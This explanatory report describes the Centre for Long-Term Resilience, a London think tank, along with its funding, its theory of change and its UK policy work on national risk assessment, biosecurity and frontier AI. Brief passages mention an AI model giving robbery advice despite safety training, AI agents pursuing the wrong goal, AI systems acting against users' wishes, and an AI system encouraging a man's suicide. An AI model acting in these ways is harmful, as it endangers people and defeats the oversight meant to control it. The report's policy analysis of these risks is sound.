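# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: its theory of change and its strategy on extreme risks

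## What the Centre is and how it tries to change policy

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that advises the UK government on how to prevent and prepare for global disasters. Its staff work on artificial intelligence (AI), biological threats such as pandemics, and how governments manage risk in general. It had 15 staff in November 2024, up from eight a year earlier, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a summary of the company's official filings.

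Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded the Centre after working in government. Mercer, a lawyer by training, was head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, which ran UK overseas aid until 2020. He also wrote speeches and advised on policy in the office of its Secretary of State, the minister in charge. Before that he helped run a London public affairs consultancy whose clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, according to his profile at CSER, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dannreuther's CSER profile lists work across seven departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others. Neither profile mentions a career in AI or biology. The founders knew how a proposal moves through a department, and both profiles describe the Centre as connecting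 policymakers with leading academics.

The Centre's legal entity, Alpenglow Group Limited, is a non-profit company without shareholders that dates from 11 November 2019. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED (12308171)*, the official register entry, lists Mercer as a director from that day. Three specialists joined the board in February and March 2020. Dannreuther became a director only that December and left the board at the end of 2024. A 2023 TIME profile of Jess Whittlestone, the Centre's head of AI policy, gives the founding date as 2020. That is a fair date for the working organisation, which at first also used the name Alpenglow in public.

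### What counts as an extreme risk

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience defines extreme risks as "high impact threats with global reach". Its examples are natural or AI-engineered pandemics, the handover of more and more important decisions to AI, AI-driven threats to democracies, and major accidents from the use of AI in critical national infrastructure. It also counts nuclear weapon use and extreme climate impacts as extreme risks, but does not currently focus on them.

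This definition sets no threshold in deaths or money, but the Centre's job advert *Biosecurity Policy Manager* limits the biosecurity team's work to events worse than the Covid-19 pandemic, up to and including human extinction. The AI examples are less specific, since a gradual handover of decisions to machines could do great harm without any single event to measure.

The likeliest reason for leaving out nuclear war and climate change is the way the Centre chooses projects. According to the same advert, the biosecurity team weighs the size of a risk along with its "importance, neglectedness and tractability", which favours problems that few other people work on and that policy can realistically change. Nuclear arms control and climate policy have had large expert communities for decades, so fifteen more people would add little. The boundary has moved, though. An early version of EA Forum's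 *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry listed climate change beside AI and biosecurity as a focus. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.)

### Where advice enters UK government

Whitehall, the London street where many ministries stand, is shorthand for the central departments and their civil servants. Ministers are the politicians who head departments and make the decisions. Civil servants keep their jobs when governments change and write most policy drafts. The Cabinet Office assesses the main risks to the country in the internal National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and the government publishes a version as the National Risk Register. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on AI. Parliament, made up of the House of Commons and the House of Lords, scrutinises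 ministers and their departments, partly through committees that take written and oral evidence from outsiders.

The Centre's staff work at nearly every one of these points. An update from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on March to May 2024 gives a good idea of the spread. In those three months staff:

- completed a brief for DSIT on how developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) should govern risk, and advised several of its policy teams;
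- sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, meaning lasting challenges that gradually erode the economy, society or security;
- gave written evidence to the Commons Public Accounts Committee on government's own use of AI, and oral evidence to a Lords committee on engineering biology;
- joined a roundtable with Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State at DSIT;
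- briefed representatives of Labour, then in opposition, on a new structure for managing risk in government.

Labour won the general election that July, so the Centre's proposals had reached the next government before it took office. This shows the practical value of a non-partisan stance to an organisation that depends on access to policymakers.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which its activities should lead to the result it wants. The version below is reconstructed from the Centre's descriptions of its purpose and activities and from *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a 2023 profile in which Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, recommends the Centre for funding.

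1. Ministers and officials attend to the urgent over the important. The Centre calls this "a permanent feature of modern government" and gives it as the reason for its own existence. A pandemic that may come in ten years loses out to whatever is in this week's news.
2. Departments lack the expertise and staff to make up for it. Founders Pledge names AI safety, biosecurity and systemic risk as fields that need knowledge and resources governments often do not have. On this view the obstacle is seldom that officials disagree. Nobody in the building has the time or background to write the policy.
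3. An outside body supplies what the Centre calls "extra hands". A copy of its home page from March 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, lists the forms this takes: explaining extreme risks to decision-makers and the public, advising on and red-teaming policy decisions (looking deliberately for the faults in a plan before events expose them), running workshops, developing specific recommendations, and helping to place experts in government.
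4. Government adopts some of the proposals. The Centre argues that "relatively small and inexpensive changes" can make extreme events less likely and improve the response to them, and it compares the cost to an insurance premium. Founders Pledge's examples include a longer time horizon for the NSRA, five years in place of two.
5. Other countries follow. The Centre sees the UK as a "national policy test-bed and trendsetter", a convener of international meetings, and an ally whose views carry weight in the United States and the European Union.

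If urgent business crowds out long-term risk, it can also crowd out the Centre's briefings on the subject. The Centre seems to avoid this problem by focusing on scheduled work, such as risk assessments, strategy reviews and consultations, which officials have to finish whatever else is happening. For example, it sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on assessments that officials were already writing, which saved them effort. This approach works less well for a proposal that needs a new law or a large budget, because a minister has to choose it over something else.

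Adopting a recommendation also does not necessarily make the country safer. A department can repeat a think tank's wording in a strategy and never fund what it promises. Founders Pledge argues that UK policies could spread abroad because of the country's diplomatic standing, but the profile gives no example of this happening. The Centre also tries to influence policy abroad directly. In November 2025, its biosecurity team submitted written evidence to the European Union's consultation on a planned Biotech Act.

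The premise that government lacks outside help is probably less true than it was in 2019, at least for AI. In December 2026, two much older institutes were offering ministers advice on AI: the foreign-affairs institute Chatham House and the Institute for Government, a think tank on how government works. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* was addressed to Andy Burnham's government.

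### Why the UK

The founders' contacts and experience were in Whitehall, which may be reason enough for a new organisation with a handful of staff to focus on the UK. Founders Pledge's profile gives more general reasons. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London. Specialist research groups are nearby, with CSER in Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The UK is a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, has the world's sixth-largest economy and is a close ally of the United States. When the profile appeared, the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just announced a global AI safety summit for that autumn and wanted to make the country the home of AI safety regulation worldwide.

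The case depends on a small team getting to know most of the relevant officials in one mid-sized government, and on that government influencing larger ones. The strategy could fail if that influence is too weak. In Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the UK can use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to lead on guardrails against loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. But he adds that the UK needs the United States and China on board. Even well-designed British rules do little about a model that a company trains and runs elsewhere.

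### Between a university and a campaign

The Centre recruits from universities, but its staff spend their time differently from academics. Whittlestone held research posts at Cambridge before joining, and TIME reported in 2023 that she spent much of her time advising officials on the technical details behind AI policy. The biosecurity advert, which had a deadline of January 2026, divides the job into about 60 per cent policy development, 25 per cent dealings with government and other outside contacts, and 15 per cent work for the wider team. The duties include literature reviews, independent research and analysis requested by officials. The Centre also wants senior candidates to revise their plans quickly "in light of new intelligence or political shifts". Academics can spend years on a question and publish when the answer is ready, but policy advice is usually wasted if it misses the closing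 date of a consultation.

ControlAI, a UK advocacy organisation, takes a more public route to the same politicians. According to Longterm Wiki, it has briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of more than 100 UK parliamentarians. This support is easy to count and puts outside pressure on ministers, but it does not settle the wording of a regulation, which is the Centre's focus. However, an organisation that works from the inside depends on officials' goodwill, so it is probably reluctant to attack their minister in public.

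The Centre also speaks in public. In March 2024 it published an opinion article in the New Statesman and a letter in the Financial Times, and Founders Pledge counts "mainstreaming" extreme risks among politicians, the media and the public as one of the Centre's core activities. But in 2024 the Centre described much of its work as workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government.

### The trouble with private advice

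Outsiders cannot easily check work of this kind, so bad advice could escape scrutiny. Nobody outside government can compare the Cabinet Office's drafts before and after the Centre's six commentaries to judge whether the comments were good or changed the text. The biosecurity advert also calls for "a high level of confidentiality and discretion when required".

The published criticism closest to this point concerns the Frontier AI Taskforce, the expert team that Sunak's government set up inside DSIT in 2023, rather than the Centre. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning group The Citizens, alleged conflicts of interest among the Taskforce's members, objected to the influence of effective altruism and of large technology companies, and asked for more openness about how ministers had chosen the members. The complaint about appointments does not apply to the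 Centre, which holds no public office, but the one about openness does, since officials also choose which outsiders see their drafts.

The Centre has a reason to keep some of its work private. Officials would not show early drafts to an organisation that published them, and early drafts are the easiest to change. The Centre also makes a good deal of its work public. Parliamentary committees normally publish the evidence they receive, and in March 2024 the Centre published its full recommendations on the misuse of AI tools for biology. Its update for that spring listed both public and private work. For the private work, the list gives the subjects the Centre raised and with whom, but not what it told them or what they did in response. Claims about its influence therefore rely heavily on its own account and on those of donors' advisers such as Founders Pledge, which have a reason to present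 the Centre as a good investment.

### Who pays

The Centre runs largely on philanthropy. A later version of the EA Forum entry lists its funding sources up to 2022, based partly on the Centre's 2022 annual report. Two other funders have since published grants to the Centre, in Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023) and Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024). Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving, is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

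| Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $2.8 million | total to June 2022 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | total to June 2022 |
| Unnamed private foundation | over £1 million | 2022 annual report |
| Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | 2022 annual report |
| Future of Life Institute | $769,000 | page dated December 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching | August 2024 |

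The funding in the last row changed the scale of the organisation. Open Philanthropy offered to match other donors' gifts pound for pound, up to £3 million. If the Centre raises enough to claim the full match, the package will total £10 million. The match rewards the Centre for finding other donors, but Open Philanthropy would still supply £7 million, or 70 per cent of the total. At the end of November 2024 the Centre had £3.84 million in the bank, £1.08 million more than a year before.

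Critics of this kind of funding worry about whose problems get attention. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present-day effects of AI, accepts in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks matter. But it objects that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that gives great weight to the far future) "receive outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. The Citizens traced grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of the Centre's main backers, to one taskforce member, and noted that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In Washington, Open Philanthropy has paid for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and critics there feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers away from rules that bind companies now. The Centre's help with expert placements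 could raise the same concern.

The Centre calls itself independent and non-partisan, and repeated this when it announced the Open Philanthropy grant in October 2024, in a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki. It acknowledges the influence of "some of the ideas of effective altruism", mainly the focus on important, neglected and tractable problems. It also cites academic work on catastrophic risk, private-sector risk management, and social justice, by which it means concern for the victims of events such as Covid-19. The biosecurity team puts the effective altruist ideas into practice by ranking its projects on importance, neglectedness and tractability.

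Whittlestone's public remarks suggest that donors don't decide the Centre's positions. She told TIME that attention to extreme risks had perhaps "gone too far" in UK policy, at the expense of inequality, disinformation and concentrated power. She doubted AI companies' claims about the benefits of their products and wanted accountability beyond voluntary promises. She hoped to avoid the conflicts of interest that come with an industry job, although she had worked with prominent AI companies on safety policy. In addition, the grants from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute are for general support, which leaves the choice of projects to the Centre.

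The worry remains, because a donor can shape policy without dictating advice. It can fund people who already share its priorities, and a department short of staff will then find free expert help on engineered pandemics more easily than on, say, biased welfare algorithms. A wider range of funders would help, and the government now appears to be one of them. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that UK government money supports the Loss of Control Observatory, the Centre's project to collect reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. This funding makes the Centre less dependent on philanthropists, but it comes from a government whose AI policy the Centre is supposed to criticise.

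## 2021 to 2023: government risk management and biological security

On 2 June 2021 the Centre published *Future Proof*, a programme for government by Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Eight other researchers contributed, all but one of them from Oxford or Cambridge. They included Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge.

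The paper argued that the months after Covid-19 were an unusually good time to ask for change. The pandemic had cost the UK over £300 billion in 2020 alone, and the paper predicted that public support for prevention would fade. There were also several government plans to influence. The Integrated Review of security and foreign policy had promised a national resilience strategy in March 2021, and an AI strategy, a review of biological security and a Spending Review were due. The paper therefore made proposals for the next twelve months and included costs for many of them.

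| Area | Main proposals | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A better NSRA, the three lines model and a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3 million a year |
| Risk management | A permanent red team to run scenario exercises | £0.8 million a year |
| Risk management | A safety regulator for defence software | £5 million a year |
| Biosecurity | One body responsible for all biological threats | £1 million a year |
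| Biosecurity | A Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1 million a year |
| Biosecurity | A prize for clinical metagenomics, which identifies unknown pathogens by sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample | £3 million once |
| Biosecurity | Screening of all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens | None given |
| AI | Government capacity to track AI progress | £0.6 million a year |
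| AI | Placements for AI experts in Parliament and the civil service | £1.5 million a year |
| AI | Stress-testing of AI systems throughout their lifetime | £0.2 million a year |
| AI | A commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control | None given |
| Research | Free computing power for AI safety and socially useful projects | £35 million a year |

The annual costs add up to about £53 million, two thirds of it for computing power. The remaining £18 million or so is far less than a pandemic would cost. Money was probably not the main obstacle, though. A Chief Risk Officer is cheap to employ, but the post would let an official question ministers' plans, and ministers might well dislike that.

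### How the national assessment can miss extreme risks

The risk management chapter begins with the NSRA, because departments plan for the risks it contains. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning described how officials produced it at the time in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Every two years, each department wrote a scenario for every risk it was responsible for, and scored it from one to five for both impact and likelihood of happening within two years. Outside experts and chief scientific advisers reviewed the results, and the Cabinet Office plotted them on a grid. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks.

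The length of a risk assessment's horizon matters much more for growing risks than for steady ones. A hazard with a steady 1 per cent chance of striking each year has about a 2 per cent chance of striking over two years and 5 per cent over five. The chances of other rare, steady hazards rise in roughly the same proportion, so a longer horizon hardly changes their ranking. But if a dangerous laboratory technique is beyond almost everyone today and will be within reach of thousands of people in ten years, its risk scores near zero in a two-year assessment. That score gives the government no reason to start on defences that take a decade to build.

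Sam Hilton, a Cambridge research affiliate who wrote the risk management chapter, had already made this criticism in February 2021. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the Lords committee, he added that officials left out any scenario less likely than one in 100,000 years. Applying that rule requires a decent estimate of likelihood, which nobody has for an unprecedented threat. He also objected that the impact scale stopped at five, the score for any event with more than 1,000 deaths. If the scale had continued in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored seven or eight.

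A separate problem is how officials choose the scenarios. They use a "reasonable worst case", which they judge to fall between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Hilton found signs that they chose some scenarios partly because government could reasonably prepare for them. He cited the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that planners had considered a bird flu that killed 60 per cent of the people it infected. They judged this almost impossible to prepare for and used the 1918 flu pandemic instead. This makes sense for planning hospital capacity, but officials then put the same scenario on the grid as though it measured how bad a pandemic could be.

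The system's best-known failure came more from its scenarios than from how far ahead it assessed risks. In 2017 the Cabinet Office estimated that a new infectious disease other than flu could cause up to 100 deaths in the UK and that pandemic flu could cause as many as 750,000, and planners prepared for flu. The mistake occurred even though the 2017 register covered the next five years.

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office team behind the NSRA, gave the Lords committee a case for the shorter horizon. He said that officials could describe a risk in more detail over a short period, and that uncertainty grew over longer ones. This is a good argument for terrorist plots, which change quickly, but a much weaker one for volcanoes or new technologies.

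### The three lines model

Better assessment does little if nobody acts on it. In 2021 the Cabinet Office could not formally audit a department's plans, so a Secretary of State could own a risk and prepare badly for it without any official having the power to step in. Ord and colleagues proposed to borrow the "three lines of defence" that many companies use:

1. **Departments** would own the risks, as they do now, with new units of two to six civil servants for extreme ones. An initial assessment suggested eight units. One might protect the electricity grid against solar storms and cyberattacks.
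2. **An Office of Risk Management**, under a Chief Risk Officer, would assign each risk to a minister, check the plans and hold ministers to account for them.
3. **A National Extreme Risks Institute** would audit the system from outside government. It would answer to Parliament, employ experts with security clearance, and ideally live off an endowment that the Treasury could not cut.

Before Covid-19, the health department's pandemic strategy covered influenza and had no plan for a lockdown. Under the model, the Chief Risk Officer could have asked what would happen if the next pandemic was not flu, and told the health secretary to produce a broader plan. The Institute would have examined the same plan independently of both. Neither check guarantees a better answer, but each would have given the government another chance to notice the gap before 2020.

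Ord and colleagues acknowledged that the new bodies could become another silo, and proposed an oversight committee to connect them. They also offered a lighter option, in which the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, would take over the outside reviews. That option would keep outside scrutiny but lose the specialist knowledge of extreme risks.

The Lords committee had also called for a Chief Risk Officer to head an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) promised only to consider both ideas, and warned against weakening the accountability of the people who manage each risk. A minister whose plan had failed could, for example, point out that the Chief Risk Officer had approved it. The Centre's answer appears in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a briefing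 from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that Ord and Mercer signed with its then head, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Under the briefing's proposal, departments would still own their risks, and the officer would be like a conductor, who isn't expected to play the solos.

I find neither argument decisive, and a practical difficulty sits underneath both.

A Chief Risk Officer in Whitehall would have to persuade a Secretary of State, or get the prime minister to persuade them, whereas a company's board can dismiss a manager who ignores the risk officer.

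### Ginns's evidence to Parliament

The government published its promised resilience strategy in December 2022 as the Resilience Framework. It created a Head of Resilience and a Resilience Directorate for long-term work, separate from the unit that handles live crises. In the same week, Ginns and Dannreuther (2022), in *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, called the framework "a welcome first step".

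James Ginns, the Centre's head of risk management policy, was more critical when he gave evidence on 27 March 2023 for *UK Resilience* (2023), by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. He told the committee that the framework was not the fundamental change a former minister had called for. There was no Chief Risk Officer, no independent institute and no three lines model. Without them, he said, it would remain unclear who had to reduce which risk, and departments would keep working in isolation from one another. He welcomed the split between crisis response and long-term work, because long-term work had suffered when one team did both.

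Another witness, Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, supported much of the Centre's criticism. He pointed out that the new resilience director reported to two bosses and might struggle to make more senior officials in other departments listen. But the Centre had not got what it wanted on its largest structural proposal, and it was still asking for a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute in a later, undated set of recommendations.

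### Did the Centre lengthen the horizon?

Founders Pledge lists the NSRA's move from two years to five among the policy changes the Centre contributed to. Dates and documents can show whether the Centre asked for the change before the government decided, and whether it got what it asked for. It is much harder to show that the Centre made the decision more likely, because that depends on who else was asking and what reasons the government gave.

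| Date | Who | Position on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Hilton | Two years is inadequate |
| June 2021 | Ord and colleagues | The NSRA tends to exclude future risks; the chapter on it names no number of years |
| December 2021 | House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning | Five years, plus 15-year assessments for chronic, unlikely and the most significant risks |
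| 2022 | Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer | "Well beyond two years" |
| March 2022 | UK Government | Up to five years where appropriate, but not for all risks |
| March 2023 | Ginns | At least 15 years |

People in the Centre's circle clearly made this complaint early. But the five-year figure came from the Lords committee, which had heard the same complaint from people with more power over the NSRA than any think tank. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who reviewed the assessment before ministers approved it, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

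The government's own explanation supports the same conclusion. In its March 2022 response, the government credited the Lords committee and a review it had commissioned from the Royal Academy of Engineering. It counted several hundred contributors in all but did not name the Centre. The Academy's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* recommended setting the timeline for each risk according to need, which is close to what officials did.

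According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, the NSRA was originally meant to look 20 years ahead. Hilton reported that officials cut the horizon from five years to two in 2019. Returning to five years therefore reversed a recent decision, which is usually easier than winning a new one.

The Centre's strongest claim to influence rests on its connections to the Lords committee. Hilton wrote that he had worked for Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre, on the campaign to set the committee up. Rees and Lord Browne both sat on the committee and endorsed *Future Proof*. Cassidy Nelson, a member of the Centre's board, gave evidence. These connections may well have shaped the committee's recommendations, but the Lords appointed the committee in October 2020, eight months before *Future Proof* came out, and Cambridge deserves at least as much of the credit as the Centre.

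It is therefore fair, if generous, to say that the Centre "contributed" to the longer horizon. The government would probably have extended it without the Centre, because the chief scientific adviser, a parliamentary committee and the government's own reviewers all disliked the fixed two-year limit.

Founders Pledge also leaves out an important limit. The UK Government's Resilience Framework (2023) records that the 2022 NSRA used a longer timescale. According to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials now assess non-malicious risks, such as accidents and severe weather, over five years, but still assess malicious ones, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, over two, because they consider estimates of malicious risks too uncertain after that. They therefore assess an accidental leak from a laboratory over five years, but a deliberate release of the same pathogen over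 only two. Engineered pandemics are among the Centre's main concerns, so the reform left out much of what it cared about most. Ginns had asked for 15 years because even a five-year assessment would miss a danger that is ten years away.

### Chronic risks

In March 2022 the government planned to keep chronic, or slow-moving, risks in the NSRA but assess them with a separate method. By the time officials finished the 2022 assessment, they had removed these risks altogether. The 2023 public register also left them out, apart from short descriptions of climate change, antimicrobial resistance, organised crime and AI as examples. In the register, the government promised a new process for assessing chronic risks.

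Ginns told the joint committee that the chronic list must not become a "secondary or subordinate register". He also wanted officials to study vulnerability, meaning how well existing defences would hold, for both sudden and slow risks. The boundary between the two is awkward for AI because, as the government wrote, AI has implications for both. A gradual loss of economic competitiveness and a sudden AI-enabled attack would need very different plans.

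In December 2023 the UK Government reported that it was still working on how to define chronic risks. The Centre sent its six commentaries on draft assessments the following spring, and the government published its Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. The Centre has a better claim to influence on this analysis than on the horizon, because it commented on the text while officials were writing it. But it is unknown how much those private comments changed, and others, including the Lords committee, also supported assessing chronic risks over a longer period.

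Officials have only partly met Ginns's request on vulnerability. In its later recommendations, the Centre noted that they applied a vulnerability method to chronic risks and asked them to extend it to acute ones.

### The Biological Security Strategy

The UK already had a Biological Security Strategy, from 2018. One of its 48 pages dealt with implementation, and a witness told the Lords committee that officials had carried out "very little" of the strategy before Covid-19. The government announced a review in the spring of 2021, before *Future Proof* appeared, so the Centre cannot take credit for the decision to write a new one. Founders Pledge says, however, that the Centre helped the Cabinet Office with the new version, which "relied on CLTR's expertise and network" and included the Centre's recommendations.

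The strategy came out in June 2023. Its closest match to the recommendations in *Future Proof* is the Biosecurity Leadership Council. *Future Proof* had proposed a council with that name to bring together government, academia and business, and the government promised one. This is better evidence of influence than a shared general aim, but the name alone proves little because the government already had a Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which Ord and colleagues had suggested as a model.

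The first biosecurity proposal, for a single body responsible for every biological threat, had a weaker result. It called for a National Centre for Biosecurity or, failing that, a wider role for the new UK Health Security Agency. The strategy instead gave one minister the lead and a duty to report to Parliament, which makes it clearer who is accountable but does not create a specialist institution. In June 2025 the government announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre at Weybridge in Surrey, but this is a laboratory complex for animal diseases and does not have the proposed body's wide remit over bioweapons, new technology and pandemic defences.

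Policy on DNA synthesis has followed a similar course. Companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order parts of a dangerous virus. Ord and colleagues wanted every order screened, with regulation if the companies could not achieve that themselves. In October 2024 the government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers. Careful suppliers would probably have screened their orders anyway, but others could ignore the guidance, and an attacker would need to find only one that did.

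## 2022 to 2024: the growing focus on frontier AI

The Centre's first policy hire was an AI specialist, Jess Whittlestone. *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* named her as Head of AI Policy, starting in March 2022. Longterm Wiki's copy of the notice is dated 17 December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whittlestone had been deputy director of a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, and had helped write the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. The Centre also hired Gabriella Overödder to manage its growth from two people to six by the summer.

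AI was the first of the three areas to get a head. James Ginns joined a month after Whittlestone to run risk management policy, and Cassidy Nelson later took charge of biosecurity.

### The Ministry of Defence's AI strategy

The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) about three months after Whittlestone started the job. Founders Pledge counts the strategy among the Centre's successes and says the ministry adopted many of the Centre's recommendations. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues had commented on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy. Their response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, lists four commitments that reflected their advice: to consider extreme risks, to build rigorous safety processes, to promote responsible use internationally, and to develop new ways of testing AI systems.

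The commitment on extreme risks is the best evidence of influence. The ministry promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise", a phrase typical of catastrophic risk researchers but unusual for a defence ministry. It probably came from these advisers or from someone who had read their work. But the ministry promised only to consider such risks, in a strategy whose main aim is to adopt AI "at pace and scale". Almost any adviser on AI safety or ethics would have requested the other three commitments. The government's own data ethics advisers also worked on the policy and developed its ethical principles with the ministry, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).

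The Centre also shares credit for the response with its co-authors. Of the seven signatories, five worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and only Whittlestone at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

*Future Proof* had called for a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The ministry's strategy guarantees only human political control of nuclear weapons, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording leaves room for AI in early warning, for example, where a false alarm could mislead the people in control.

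Whittlestone and colleagues also doubted that the ministry's existing safety rules would work for AI. Unlike a simple statistical model with fixed parameters, a system that keeps learning in use may behave differently after approval, so a single check before purchase reveals little about its later behaviour. They suggested using the three lines model to assign responsibility and setting up a panel of experts on extreme risks from military AI. Neither suggestion is in the strategy, because they made both after it was published.

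### ChatGPT, Bletchley and the demand for advice

On 22 September 2022 the Centre published three sets of policy proposals, one each for AI, biosecurity and risk management. Four days later Whittlestone responded to the government's plan for a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation, which relied on existing regulators to cover their own sectors. Her evidence to a Commons committee on 28 November, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, argued that regulators would need outside expertise to spot gaps between sectors, and that extreme risks might call for rules that apply across sectors and address problems before they arise.

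ChatGPT came out two days later and made the argument much easier to explain. One model could draft a contract, answer a medical question and write a student's essay, so no single regulator was responsible for it. By the following summer the government had two messages on AI, as Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) observed in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*. Its White Paper on regulation stressed the danger of stifling investment, while the prime minister and other senior ministers talked regularly about safety.

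After this discussion, the Bletchley summit of November 2023 gave officials work to do on frontier AI. Representatives of 28 countries attended and agreed to support scientific research into AI safety, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*. Whittlestone attended on the first day. The government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described what good policies might include. For example, a company would decide in advance what level of risk was too high and which safeguards each level required, and would be ready to pause development if those safeguards were missing.

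Before 2023 the Centre had to persuade officials that extreme risks from AI deserved attention at all. After Bletchley, officials needed answers to more practical questions, such as who inside a company should check that it keeps to its own thresholds. In February 2024 the UK Government set out its "early thinking" on binding requirements for developers of the most capable models and listed questions to explore with experts. The Centre replied within days, in a post by Whittlestone, Tommy Shaffer Shane and Ben Robinson, that the UK was heading in the right direction but had to move faster.

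The government was also building its own expertise. The new AI Safety Institute (AISI) could test models before release, which a small think tank could not do. The Centre's work from this period is mostly about designing rules and institutions, probably because officials still needed help with that.

### The framework of 2023

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* appeared in August 2023, three months before the summit. The Centre produced it with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Whittlestone was one of its five authors. It divides the life of an AI system into three stages, according to where risks arise:

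1. **Design, training and testing.** Developers may use personal data without consent, leave a model open to theft, or consume a lot of energy. They may also create dangerous capabilities, or a model that does not follow their intentions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but it still gave detailed advice on how to commit a robbery.
2. **Deployment and usage.** A system may fail in a hospital or on a power grid, or someone may use it to do harm. Problems left over from training can make both more likely.
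3. **Longer-term deployment and diffusion.** Some effects build up only as AI spreads through society. The displacement of jobs is one trend that the paper wanted government to measure.

Janjeva and colleagues wanted government to act as close to the source of a risk as possible. A health regulator can set rules for an AI system that analyses medical scans because it knows what the system is for. But nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so some rules have to apply to its developer before release. This is the main argument for treating frontier AI as a separate policy area.

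The recommendations serve three policy goals.

| Goal | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Visibility and understanding | Reports on models to regulators; systematic analysis of incidents; better measures of trends such as job displacement |
| Good practice | Training methods that protect personal data; impact assessments before release and monitoring after it; watermarks for AI-generated content |
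| Incentives and enforcement | Investment in AI assurance; red lines against autonomous agents in critical infrastructure; licensing, registration and liability |

The goals depend on one another. A regulator that never hears about failures cannot tell which practices prevent them, so it would have little basis for setting licence conditions.

The framework deliberately avoids comparing the size of different risks, which limits its practical use. An official who could fund only one of the nine measures would not learn which to choose. This is odd for an organisation that normally picks problems by their importance. The paper was probably meant to unite people who disagreed. It describes a long-running split between experts on present harms and experts on future ones, and argues that sorting risks by whether they are "existential" is often unhelpful. A minister could accept the framework without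 taking a side, but it gives less indication than *Future Proof* did of what the Centre considered most urgent.

### Incident reporting

The analysis of incidents, one of nine recommendations in 2023, became a full proposal in 2024. The Centre first raised it that spring in evidence to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, and Shaffer Shane then made the full case in *AI incident reporting*. In aviation and medicine, authorities collect and investigate reports of failures so that one airline or hospital can learn from another's mistake. The UK had no effective equivalent for AI. Some regulators would receive reports from their own sectors, but Shaffer Shane expected them to miss new kinds of harm from frontier models.

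He listed four kinds of incident that DSIT would fail to see:

- failures in the most capable models, such as discrimination or an AI agent that pursues the wrong goal;
- errors in government's own systems, which might wrongly stop someone's benefits or misgrade a student's exam;
- misuse, such as a disinformation campaign or an attempt to develop a biological weapon;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after an AI system encouraged him to.

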